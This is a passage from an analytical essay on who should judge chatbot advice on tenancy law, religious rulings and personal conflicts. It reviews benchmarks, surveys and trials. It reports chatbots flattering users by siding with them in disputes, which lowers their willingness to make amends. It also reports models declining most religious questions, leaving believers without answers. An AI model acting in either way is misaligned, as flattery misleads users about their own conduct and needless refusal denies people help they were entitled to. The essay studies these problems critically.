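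Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Assume that a tenant with a lawyer has a 90% chance of filing a valid response on time. On her own with only the referral, she has a 30% chance. With the specific answer she has a 70% chance, which allows for the risk of a wrong deadline. If h is her chance of reaching a lawyer in time, the referral gives her

0.9h + 0.3(1 − h)

The specific answer gives her a 70% chance if she relies on it alone. If she also looks for a lawyer, her chance is 0.9h + 0.7(1 − h).

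| Chance of reaching a lawyer | Referral only | Specific answer only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 84% | 70% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 70% |

The referral beats the specific answer only if the tenant has more than a two-thirds chance of reaching a lawyer. A chatbot that gives both does best in the first two rows, and no worse than the specific answer in the last, as long as the advice doesn't discourage her from calling. The attorneys in the audit by Escher and colleagues feared that it would. This is a serious worry for a tenant who could easily get a lawyer, because if adding the specific answer cut her chance of seeing one from 90% to below 70%, she would have been better off with the referral alone. But a tenant whom legal aid would have turned away loses nothing if the advice stops her from calling.

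The table undervalues legal help, because a lawyer can do much more than file a form on time, such as negotiate with the landlord. The 70% could also be far too high. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) points out that people without lawyers give chatbots the descriptions most likely to cause errors, and are the least able to notice them. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court documents with AI do worse in court, though people with weak cases may be more likely to draft their own. They are right that nobody should assume a chatbot is better than nothing. Researchers could test this by giving some tenants a specific answer and others a referral, then counting how many filed on time.

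The chatbot can also make its advice less risky by telling the tenant to check the deadline on her papers and confirm it with the court clerk. It should ask what she wants, because no lawyer can decide that for her. She may rather move out, if she gets an extra month to find somewhere else, than fight to keep a flat without heating.

Raters who see only the question can't take any of this into account. A lawyer may assume the user can see a lawyer, while a lay rater may not think about lawyers at all. The experts in the 2023 workshops listed the user's access to help as a factor, so developers should state it in the test case. They could ask raters to judge the two answers once for a tenant who can pay a lawyer, and again for one whom legal aid has turned away.

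### Whom the licensing rules protect

In the United States, the second chatbot's answer may break the rules against unauthorised practice of law. These rules differ by state, but in general people without a licence may give legal information but may not apply the law to someone's particular situation. A website can explain that disrepair is sometimes a defence to eviction, but only a lawyer can tell this tenant that her broken heating gives her that defence. The rules also restrict drafting legal documents and appearing in court for someone else, and people who break them can face fines or jail.

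Supporters say the rules protect clients. Lawyers have to pass exams and character checks, keep clients' secrets and avoid conflicts of interest. A client who gets bad advice can sue for malpractice or complain to a body that can suspend the lawyer's licence. Someone who gets bad advice from an unlicensed adviser has fewer remedies, and none may be enough to make up for the harm. Some immigrants who relied on unlicensed advisers have missed deadlines for legal residency and been deported.

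Critics reply that the rules protect lawyers' income by keeping out cheaper competitors. Escher and colleagues, who want authorities to enforce the rules against chatbots, acknowledge that lawyers file more complaints about unauthorised practice than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials report few serious injuries to consumers in a given year.

That evidence has more than one explanation. A deported client is unlikely to file a complaint, and a lawyer may be the first to discover the damage when a client finally comes for help. Still, if unlicensed advice often did serious harm, officials whose job is to look for it should find more than a few cases. The rules could easily serve both purposes. The case for protecting clients is strongest when a mistake is irreversible and the person could have seen a lawyer instead, and much weaker for the tenant, who may lose her home by default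 if nobody tells her to respond.

Whether the rules apply to chatbots is unsettled. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practised law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a tool and not a "person" who can practise law. Legislatures can change the rules, as Texas did after a federal court decided in 1999 that a program for writing wills and other documents was practising law. The state exempted software that carries a disclaimer. Hagan doubts that the rules are a good measure of quality in any case, because whether an answer breaks them is weak evidence of whether it helped.

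A developer who suspects lawyers of protecting their income still has good reason to trust them on what the law says. If a lawyer says the tenant has five days, he can cite the statute, and anyone can look it up. His view that the chatbot should have sent her to a lawyer deserves more suspicion, especially if he can't say what she should do when legal aid turns her away. Developers' enthusiasm for giving advice needs the same scrutiny, because a chatbot that answers more questions attracts more users.

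Lawyers also differ in whether chatbots threaten their income. A private lawyer might lose a paying client to a chatbot, but a legal aid office that already turns away half the people who ask for help loses no income when a chatbot helps one of them. A developer could therefore ask both kinds of lawyer to judge the same answers, telling them what the tenant can afford. If legal aid lawyers also preferred the referral for a tenant who had no other source of help, self-interest would be a poor explanation, and the developer should find out what harm they expected from that answer.

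## Religious advice: believers, scholars and the choice of tradition

A Baptist minister, an imam and a rabbi can each give an expert answer to the question "Who is Jesus?", but their answers conflict. If a developer hires only one of them to grade a chatbot's reply, that choice largely determines which answer is graded as correct. Legal expertise is also limited to particular places, but a tenant's address determines which law applies to her. There is no equally easy way to decide which religious tradition should answer a question.

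### Authority inside a tradition

Experts can conflict in this way even within one religion. Muslim jurists have long disagreed about whether to hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. Muhammad once did so for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. The early jurists Malik and Abu Hanifa considered this a privilege of the Prophet, not a model for other Muslims. Al-Shafi'i and Ahmad ibn Hanbal endorsed the prayer, and their side argued that claiming a privilege for the Prophet requires evidence. Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues (*Sacred or Synthetic?*, 2025) use this example to show how the four main schools of Sunni law, which go back to these four men, can draw different rulings from one story. According to *IslamicMMLU* (2026), all four schools are equally valid.

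A scholar from one of these schools can say with authority what the school teaches, and a colleague can check the claim against the school's books. This doesn't establish that the teaching is true, and scholars of other faiths won't take the first scholar's word for it. Whether the person asking should follow the teaching also depends partly on whether she accepts the school's authority. Doctors rarely face this last problem, because an antibiotic works whether or not the patient believes in it.

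Many Muslim authorities also care about who gives the answer. A fatwa is a qualified scholar's opinion on a question of Islamic law. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Indonesian organisation Nahdlatul Ulama prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, and that the International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to vet any AI output on religious matters. Part of the worry is accuracy, which better models could improve. But classical jurists also expected moral integrity from anyone who issues a fatwa, and according to a saying of the Prophet, even a jurist who errs after a sincere effort is rewarded. A high test score can't show that a chatbot has integrity or made a sincere effort. Religious scholars, like lawyers, have an interest in protecting their position, but a believer who shares their view of authority has her own reason to want a human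 scholar.

### Seven scholars and seven questions

In 2025, seven Christian scholars graded seven AI platforms on seven questions for the *AI Christian Benchmark* of The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical Protestant organisation. The organisation took the questions from popular Google searches, including "Who is Jesus?", "Does God exist?" and "Is the Bible reliable?", and put them to the platforms without further context. The scholars edited a rubric for each question and marked the replies by hand.

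The rubrics are explicit about their standpoint. A score of 65 or more broadly reflects the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that Catholic, Orthodox and most Protestant churches share. A score of 80 or more reflects The Gospel Coalition's own Foundation Documents and the historic Protestant confessions. A reply that a Catholic theologian considered perfect could therefore score below 80 because it was Catholic. The Gospel Coalition calls its panel diverse, but the scholars' biographies list evangelical and Reformed institutions and no Catholic or Orthodox ones.

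In Michael Graham's summary of the *AI Christian Benchmark*, DeepSeek R1 and the search tool Perplexity had the highest overall scores, with 64 each, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 61, GPT-4o with 59, Grok 4 with 52, Claude 4 Sonnet with 50 and Llama 3.7 with 40. Although neither of the top two reached 65, The Gospel Coalition describes their answers as broadly consistent with the Nicene Creed. The question "What is the gospel?" had an average score of 66, and no other question averaged above 57.

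The scholars penalised answers in large part for being balanced. Asked who Jesus is, GPT-4o explained what Christians believe, then what Muslims believe, then what historians and others think. The Gospel Coalition calls this an "all sides" approach and complains that similar answers from Gemini would leave most users seeing Christianity as one option among many. It also sorts the platforms by whether they guide readers towards the Christian faith or away from it. This is a judgment about the aim of the advice, and a panel of Muslim or secular scholars would want a different one.

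A few of the complaints don't depend on the panel's faith. When asked whether Jesus was a real person, Llama replied that historians are still debating it. Historians generally agree that he existed, as GPT-4o correctly reported when asked who Jesus is, so an atheist historian would mark Llama down as readily as an evangelical one.

The Gospel Coalition says every platform can score 100 if the user asks for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed. So the low scores measure the chatbots' default answers and are little evidence that they can't explain Christian teaching. It proposes that chatbots answer from the tradition a question implies, then ask whether the user wanted a different one. That works for "What is the gospel?" but not for "Does God exist?", which people of any faith or none might ask. "Who is Jesus?" could come from a Muslim, and a chatbot that assumed the user was Christian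 would open with a claim he rejects.

The remedy also doesn't settle who speaks for a tradition. The Gospel Coalition wants chatbots to follow "the consensus of its adherents", but it had scholars do the grading. It also warns that majorities can be wrong, and gives slavery as an example. If most churchgoers believed something that the creeds deny, churchgoers and theologians would grade the same reply differently, and The Gospel Coalition doesn't say which group it would follow.

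Seven questions are too few to rank the platforms precisely, as The Gospel Coalition partly concedes. It doesn't report how far the scholars agreed, so the three-point gap between first place and Gemini may mean nothing. It also attributes the differences too confidently to the companies' training decisions. Perplexity searches the web before it answers, and Llama's replies were only about a third as long as the others, which could also explain some of the differences.

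### A separate answer key for each school

Atif and colleagues avoid choosing one tradition by giving each its own answer key. Their dataset, FiqhQA, has 120 questions on matters such as prayer, fasting, and marriage and divorce. Each question comes in English and Arabic, with a separate answer for each of the four Sunni schools, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The rulings come from the Kuwaiti Fiqh Encyclopedia, a reference work that sets out where the schools differ. The researchers told each model which school to answer for, so a reply endorsing the funeral prayer for an absent person would be right for the Shafi'i school and wrong for the Maliki school.

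Scoring each school of law separately shows differences that an average would hide. In English, GPT-4o gave fully correct answers to 46% of the questions overall, but to 56% for the Hanafi school and 37% for the Maliki school. Atif and colleagues suggest that the web has more Hanafi material. They write that Gemini 2.0 Flash didn't show this disparity, but in their results it scored 50% on Hanafi rulings and 34% on Maliki ones. Either model would give followers of the Maliki school noticeably worse advice.

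The research team knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries in the answer key after noticing problems, so more errors may remain in the answers for the other schools. This probably isn't the main explanation, because Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, did best on the Shafi'i school. The study also relied heavily on GPT-4o, which drafted the questions and answers, translated them into English, and graded every model, including itself. Native Arabic speakers reviewed the drafts, and people checked a tenth of the grades. Their agreement with GPT-4o was 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic on a measure similar to kappa, so the Arabic grades are less certain.

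FiqhQA also counts refusals to answer separately from errors. Muslim jurists have a proverb that saying "I don't know" is half of knowledge. Atif and colleagues therefore told the models to say those words if they had the slightest doubt, and warned them that they would go to jail for a mistake. They tested these instructions on 48 questions in each language. In Arabic, Gemini declined 90% of the time, answered correctly 9% of the time and was wrong 1% of the time. In English, it declined 20% of the time and was wrong 40% of the time. GPT-4o never declined in English and got about 45% wrong.

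By this standard Gemini's caution in Arabic looks admirable, but it leaves nine in ten believers without an answer. How much that matters depends on whether they can ask someone else, as it did for the tenant who couldn't find a lawyer. Elmahjub and colleagues describe a Saudi "Fatwa Robot" that handles this better. It answers only from fatwas that scholars have checked, and connects the user to a live scholar when those fatwas don't cover the question.

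IslamicLegalBench extends the approach to seven schools, adding the Twelver and Zaydi schools of Shi'i Islam and the small Zahiri school to the four Sunni schools that FiqhQA covers. A professor of Islamic law drew 271 questions and answers from 38 legal texts written over some 1,200 years, and these became 718 test items. Most questions name the book and the school, so a reply has to match that source.

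Elmahjub and colleagues report that GPT-5 did best of nine models, with 67.65% of its answers correct and 21.25% containing invented or mistaken content. The remaining 11% or so were refusals and incomplete answers with nothing invented in them. They argue that a refusal is responsible behaviour and shouldn't count as a failure. But a refusal lowers the share of correct answers as much as an error does, and it helps a model's results only by keeping down the rate of invented content.

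Scholars are the right judges for this kind of test. In one item, models had to list the eight conditions that Abu Hanifa supposedly set for a contract in which the buyer pays now for later delivery, but he set only six. Llama 4 Maverick accepted the false number and invented conditions to reach eight. A trader with no training in Islamic law would have no reason to doubt the list. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40% of such false assumptions, and the worst accepted 86%.

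Two experts in Islamic law independently graded 140 of the answers, with a kappa of 0.73. That is about twice the figure for HealthBench's physicians, but it doesn't show that jurists agree more than doctors, because these two only had to decide whether each reply matched a reference answer. Specifying the school and the book removes much of what jurists disagree about. Both experts also relied on one professor's reading of seven schools.

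About 71% of the items test simple recall, such as who wrote a book or whether it discusses a certain topic, and only five require comparing positions. The score therefore measures a model's knowledge of the library more than the quality of its advice. Neither benchmark tests what a chatbot does when a believer doesn't name a school. Elmahjub and colleagues cite Malaysian scholars who recommend that an AI system either state which tradition it follows or present answers from several. Scholars could check either kind of reply for accuracy, but they aren't trained to judge which a believer would find more useful.

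### What Americans expect to hear

Researchers can instead ask the public. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* presents AllFaith, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots mention religion when people ask about matters like grief, forgiveness or marriage. According to Deseret News (2026), the universities behind it are Baylor (Baptist), Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva.

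The researchers asked 1,125 US adults whether they would expect the answer to a question to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders. The respondents gave 11,250 ratings, ranging from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The researchers then put 150 of the questions to 27 models, and another model checked the replies for any mention of religion. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports the results by topic.

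| Topic | People who expected religion | Replies that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |

These are the highest and lowest figures across the topics, with one in between. The researchers conclude that models treat religion as a subject for abstract questions and neglect it in practical ones. The table doesn't fit that conclusion well, since the models mentioned religion most often in replies about grief. In Baylor University's press release *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026), the consortium says most people expect religious perspectives in answers to ethics questions, but the table's figure for ethics is 45%.

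The size of the gap depends heavily on how the researchers chose the questions. They started with 343 and kept the 150 where people's expectations and the models' replies differed most, which guaranteed a large gap. The 343 were already a selected group. The researchers took 205 from real ChatGPT conversations, using language models to keep only questions for which a good answer would probably be incomplete without religion. The other 138 came from Latter-day Saint materials, a Jewish non-profit and researchers at two of the universities. AllFaith's standpoint is mostly in its questions, rather than in the marking as with The Gospel Coalition.

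The small number of ratings makes the selection worse. Because each question had only 32 or 33, luck affected the results, and questions whose raters happened to expect a lot of religion were more likely to make the final list. To see how large this effect could be, suppose exactly 45% of Americans would expect religion in the answer to every one of the 343 questions, and the models never mention it. The typical error for one question is then 8.8 points. If the researchers kept the 150 questions with the highest results, these would lie on average 0.90 typical errors above the truth:

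45 + 0.90 × 8.8 = 53%

Luck alone would add eight points in this extreme case. It would add less in reality, because the questions do differ and the models' replies also affected the choice.

Across all 343 questions, people's average rating was about 3, or "maybe", and it hardly varied by topic. The models generally didn't mention religion here either, so the selection of questions doesn't fully explain the gap. People's expectations for a question correlated only weakly (0.257) with how much religion appeared in the models' replies, so the models didn't reliably bring up religion where people most expected it. Noise in the ratings would have weakened any link, however.

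A bigger problem is that the researchers never asked people what they want from a chatbot. The survey's instructions introduced "ethical, moral or religious questions" that might come up between two ordinary people. A respondent with religious neighbours may well expect an answer to mention God, even if she would not want that from a chatbot. The researchers give "How old is the universe?" as an example of a mismatch, because 65% expected religion in the answer but GPT-5.4 said only that the universe is 13.8 billion years old. Many of those people might still prefer GPT-5.4's answer.

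More religious respondents also had higher expectations. The researchers call the correlation strong, though they show it only in a chart. They add that even non-religious people gave moderate ratings, which they take as a sign that people of all kinds can see religion as relevant. But a non-religious person can predict that others will bring up prayer without wanting to hear about it after a death in her family. A better survey would show people two replies to the same question, one offering religious support, and ask which they would want for themselves. It should also report religious and non-religious people's answers separately, since an average "maybe" may describe neither group.

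The marking has a similar weakness. Any mention of religion earns full credit, so a chatbot that told a grieving father to pray harder would pass. The marking may also miss religious content. The researchers present one GPT-5.4 reply as containing no religion, but it recommends talking to a "spiritual advisor", which arguably meets their own definition. They acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't measure the quality of religious content. The consortium's separate study of conversion shows why that matters. Axios reports that every model tested nudged users towards some beliefs and away from others, with a bias towards Catholicism and against atheism and Jehovah's Witnesses. If developers simply made their models mention religion more often, the models might also steer users more.

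The researchers would like chatbots to mention religious support as one possible path, or to ask whether the user wants it, which is a more modest request than the headline gap suggests. The survey gives some reason to make this offer, but it can't show what the chatbot should do next if the user accepts, because that depends on the user's tradition.

### Who gets invited

A company can also talk to religious leaders directly. Anthropic met about 15 Christian leaders in March 2026. By May it had spoken with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, according to its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026).

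Anthropic asked them what it means for an AI to be good, which traits an AI should show, and how its character can hold up under pressure without becoming sycophantic, meaning that it flatters or agrees with users instead of giving good advice. It didn't ask them to mark answers. Anthropic says it doesn't want to align its chatbot Claude with any one tradition's worldview, and hopes the conversations will inform both the document that sets out Claude's values and the behaviours the company tests for.

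In one session, scholars who study neuroscience and character formation talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience. The discussion led Anthropic to test giving Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several of the company's internal tests, though the staff don't yet know whether the reminder itself or just the pause caused the drop. Anthropic hasn't published the full results, so outsiders can't check them. Still, the company could test the scholars' idea without anyone having to share their beliefs.

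That makes it less important who attended, but it still matters for the document about Claude's values. Anthropic chose the guests and didn't name them or their groups in its post. Readers can't tell whether a tradition's critics or its women were there, or only its officials. Fifteen groups could include three branches of Christianity and one of Islam, or the reverse. Anthropic also didn't report what the guests disagreed about or which advice it turned down. OpenAI at least reported adopting some proposals from its public survey and rejecting others.

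AllFaith has a similar problem, since the four universities behind it are Christian or Jewish. A slide deck on AI and religion from the G20 Interfaith Forum (2026) calls for a broader coalition of traditions to improve both coverage and legitimacy. These goals are different, because one well-read scholar of religion could improve a benchmark's coverage of Hinduism, but Hindus might still reasonably object that they weren't consulted.

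### A believer asks about divorce

Suppose a Muslim woman in the United States tells a chatbot that her husband belittles her every day and refuses to divorce her. She follows the Hanafi school and asks whether she may leave him. The chatbot replies that Islam permits divorce as a last resort and suggests that the couple try counselling. It adds that if he still refuses, she can end the marriage herself by returning the dower, the gift he gave her when they married. The imagined verdicts below show what each group could contribute.

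A Hanafi scholar questions the advice about the dower, because classical Hanafi law requires the husband's agreement to a divorce of that kind. If she believes the chatbot, she may remarry even though her community doesn't consider her divorced. The scholar also asks whether her husband has ever told her in anger that he divorces her, because that might already have ended the marriage. An answer key like FiqhQA's could reveal the error about the husband's agreement, but not the need to ask about an earlier divorce. Atif and colleagues limited it to each school's established rulings and left out fatwas, which scholars adapt to the person's circumstances.

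A Maliki scholar would fault the reply for a different reason, that it leaves out the route most likely to help the woman. Classical Maliki jurists let a judge dissolve a marriage when the husband harms his wife, while Hanafi jurists gave her far fewer grounds. The Maliki scholar's view may still be relevant to a Hanafi woman. In 1939, British India gave Muslim wives new grounds for divorce that drew on Maliki law, and supporters of the change argued that Hanafi jurists themselves allowed such borrowing in cases of hardship. A developer with only Hanafi scholars on the panel might never hear of this route, or might hear it described only as an error.

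A national sample would probably like the reply. If 1% of 1,125 raters were Muslim, there would be about 11 of them, and perhaps one or two would be divorced. The other raters couldn't check the claim about the dower, and many would welcome it because it leaves the decision to her. They might judge her safety better than the scholars, since some would see daily belittling as abuse and ask why the chatbot suggested counselling with the husband before finding out whether she was safe. Their verdict on the aims of the advice is less useful. A rater who thinks she should simply get a civil divorce and move on has dismissed her question about what her religion allows.

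Muslims who have been through a divorce know what happens after the advice. One may have obtained a civil divorce and then found that her mosque didn't accept it. Another may have been told by an imam three times to go home and be patient, so she reads the line about counselling as a delay. They can say which documents a religious council asked for, how long it took and which relatives stopped calling. But their evidence is skewed because the group excludes people who left Islam over their divorce and couples who saved their marriage. A member who followed another school may also describe a route that the woman's own mosque doesn't accept.

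If the woman had asked whether she should leave her husband without mentioning her faith, the national sample would matter more. AllFaith's 55% for family questions suggests that many Americans wouldn't find it strange if the chatbot asked whether religion was important to her decision. But she has named her school, so what most Americans expect has little bearing on which rules the reply should explain. The verdict of divorced Muslims should count more than that of people with nothing at stake, though how much more is a question of weighting.

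The developer's hardest choice is whether to mention the Maliki position in the reply. A strict Hanafi scholar may see this as an invitation to pick whichever ruling is convenient, while a divorced woman may wish someone had told her about it years ago. The scholars can at least make sure that the reply describes both positions correctly and attributes each to the right school. The woman asking can then take the question to a scholar or council whose authority she accepts.

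## Personal advice: what people like and what helps them

No profession has official authority over questions such as whether someone should apologise to her mother. Therapists and marriage counsellors train for such questions, but most people who quarrel with a relative never see one, and no statute or book of rulings contains the answer. The person asking therefore seems the natural judge of the advice, because she knows the people involved, knows what she wants and has to live with the result.

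Suppose a woman has stopped answering her mother's calls after an argument about Christmas, and asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. It replies that she did nothing wrong, that she is entitled to protect her peace, and that her mother should make the first move. The woman gives the reply the highest rating. Her rating is good evidence that the advice was good only if people can tell whether advice helps them or just pleases them.

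### Flattering replies to conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots take the asker's side. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on who was in the wrong. In every post they chose, the vote had gone against the writer. On average, the models endorsed what the writer had done in 51% of cases. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. As The Decoder reports, the top answer on Reddit was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

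The human figure for these posts is 0%, but only because the researchers chose posts whose writers people had condemned. A second group of people wouldn't have condemned every writer, though Cheng and colleagues report that the result held up when they used crowdworkers' judgments. They also tested 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, where people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time. The models' rate was "48% higher", which probably means 48 percentage points higher, or about 87%. Both rates leave out replies that took no clear side, and a typical model took a clear side in only 885 of its 3,027 replies.

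Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined they were the writer in one of four Reddit conflicts. They read either a reply that endorsed their behaviour or one that agreed with Reddit's verdict against them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight turns with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows the difference the flattering version made.

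| | First experiment (imagined) | Second experiment (imagined) | Third experiment (real) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the flattering replies higher, though these made them less willing to make amends. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. After a critical reply, 75% of the messages contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Neither making the tone warmer or cooler nor telling people that the reply came from a human made a significant difference to their willingness to make amends. Many participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

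This counts against ratings only if making amends was the right thing to do. That is a reasonable assumption for the imagined conflicts, where many strangers had condemned the behaviour, but in the real conflicts nobody knew who had been in the wrong. One question about repair was whether people should change certain aspects of themselves, and someone who rightly stood up to a bully could reasonably answer no.

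The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, because Cheng and colleagues found that readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. The gap in the table could therefore exist because flattery made people more stubborn, because criticism made them less so, or both.

### Neutral chatbots and warning labels

A follow-up suggests that the criticism accounted for part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so the two results don't conflict directly. But removing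 the flattery alone might change little, and a chatbot might have to disagree with people to change their minds.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer study with 1,364 US adults. Some of them discussed personal problems 12 times over three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group had no chatbot. People with the flattering chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. However, they were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with others. The researchers had listed satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Cheng told Stanford University (2026) that she worries people will lose the skills to handle difficult social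 situations, but three weeks is too short to test that.

In another experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Many people can apparently distinguish a chatbot they enjoy talking to from one that gives useful advice, but a developer who only asks which chatbot they prefer won't see that distinction.

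*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could counter a chatbot's flattery by warning people about it. In the study, 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real conflict, and it took their side. Some saw a banner saying it was an AI, which had no detectable effect. Others saw a banner saying it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one version also mentioned harm to relationships. Both versions slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, but neither clearly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

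The title slightly overstates the results. The two warnings reduced people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and their belief that they were right by 0.08 to 0.09. The researchers had set 0.15 beforehand as the smallest effect worth detecting, and they can't rule out an effect of that size on the belief, because its 95% intervals extend to about 0.20. Even so, the warnings had little effect at best, and someone who has read one may rate the chatbot as less trustworthy but remain almost as convinced that she was right.

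Ratings also change with use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots had personal details about the user. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed depended more on repeated use than on whether it had those details. A regular user's rating of an answer may therefore partly reflect earlier conversations.

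### A trial with a follow-up

Willingness to apologise is only an intention. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, who followed up with participants two to three weeks later to find out what they had done with the advice. In the trial, 2,302 UK residents, broadly representative of the population, talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot had instructions to be careful, whether it had instructions to be concrete, and whether it could see personal information about the user.

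About 95% of the participants returned for the follow-up. Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The figure was 77.7% when the chatbot had personal information and 73.6% when it didn't. Even among people whose problems were, by their own account, the most severe, 62% had followed the advice.

To measure well-being, Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had talked about a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference was −0.02 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). At that point, the advice had no detectable effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. Depression or anxiety clearly worsened in about 6 to 8% of people, regardless of which conversation they had.

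The choice of control group limits what this shows. If talking to a chatbot about anything cheers people up a little, both groups would benefit and the trial would find no difference. The trial also didn't compare the chatbot with a friend or a counsellor. The chatbot offered suggestions to the hobby group too, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed advice, so "following advice" can mean something as small as trying a new recipe. One short conversation was also unlikely to resolve a serious problem, such as a failing marriage, within three weeks.

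The trial also used professionals to judge personal advice. To build a filter that would keep harmful replies from participants, the researchers recruited clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to grade sample replies for harm on a scale from 0 to 4. Agreement between the graders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across the topics, at best about the level of HealthBench's physicians. The researchers then dropped the graders who agreed least and the replies that divided the experts, and trained a model on the rest. Using this filter and a manual review, they found that 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. This is reassuring about advice that most professionals would call harmful, but less so about advice they disagree on.

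### Why ratings and outcomes can differ

In the UK trial, people who followed the chatbot's advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who didn't, and their well-being improved more. People who followed advice about hobbies showed the same pattern. A developer who had studied only the people with problems would have missed this and might have concluded that the advice worked. People who act on suggestions may already have been ready to change something, or people who feel better may credit whatever they did last.

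Even honest people can't tell from their own experience whether advice helped, because they don't see what would have happened without it. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot about a quarrel, and 60 of them would have made up within three weeks anyway. If they all follow the chatbot's advice and it makes no difference, 60 people can still truthfully report that they followed it and made up. Researchers would need a comparison group that didn't get the advice to show that it added nothing.

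Timing matters too, because right after a conversation the woman knows whether she felt understood but not yet whether her mother will call. People can also be wrong about what will help them. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes a speed-dating experiment in which students read either a profile of the person they were about to meet or another student's account of the experience. They expected the profile to be the better guide, but those who read the other student's account predicted their own experience more accurately.

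People who ask for advice can still be useful judges of its outcomes. At the follow-up, Luettgau and colleagues asked participants whether the advice had made them feel better, and those who had discussed a problem rated it no higher than those who had discussed hobbies. These later ratings agreed with the questionnaires. Developers may be right to ask the person who sought the advice, but ask too early.

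The questionnaires covered depression, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, mood, work and social life, but not whether people kept a promise, did what they thought was right or made somebody else's life worse. Someone who moves in with her dying father may sleep worse and worry more for months, yet be certain she chose well. Someone who leaves a violent partner may be more frightened three weeks later than before. A man who stops visiting his lonely mother could get a better score because he has more free time.

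Combining the scales may also have hidden some benefits. If career advice made people happier at work but didn't affect their sleep or their friendships, the combined score would change little.

### A chatbot and a newspaper ethicist

Whether the woman owes her mother a phone call is partly a moral question, and measuring sleep or mood can't answer it. Researchers have instead asked people to rate the moral quality of advice. The best-known comparison, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o with The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct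 than Appiah's, but their ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

The result shows that many readers accept a chatbot's moral advice, at least when they read it, and so might act on it. The raters could judge the advice only by their own moral views, so their ratings don't show that it was right. McGrath raised the same problem about identifying moral experts. One ethicist also can't represent the profession, because ethicists disagree about particular cases and general principles, as *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out.

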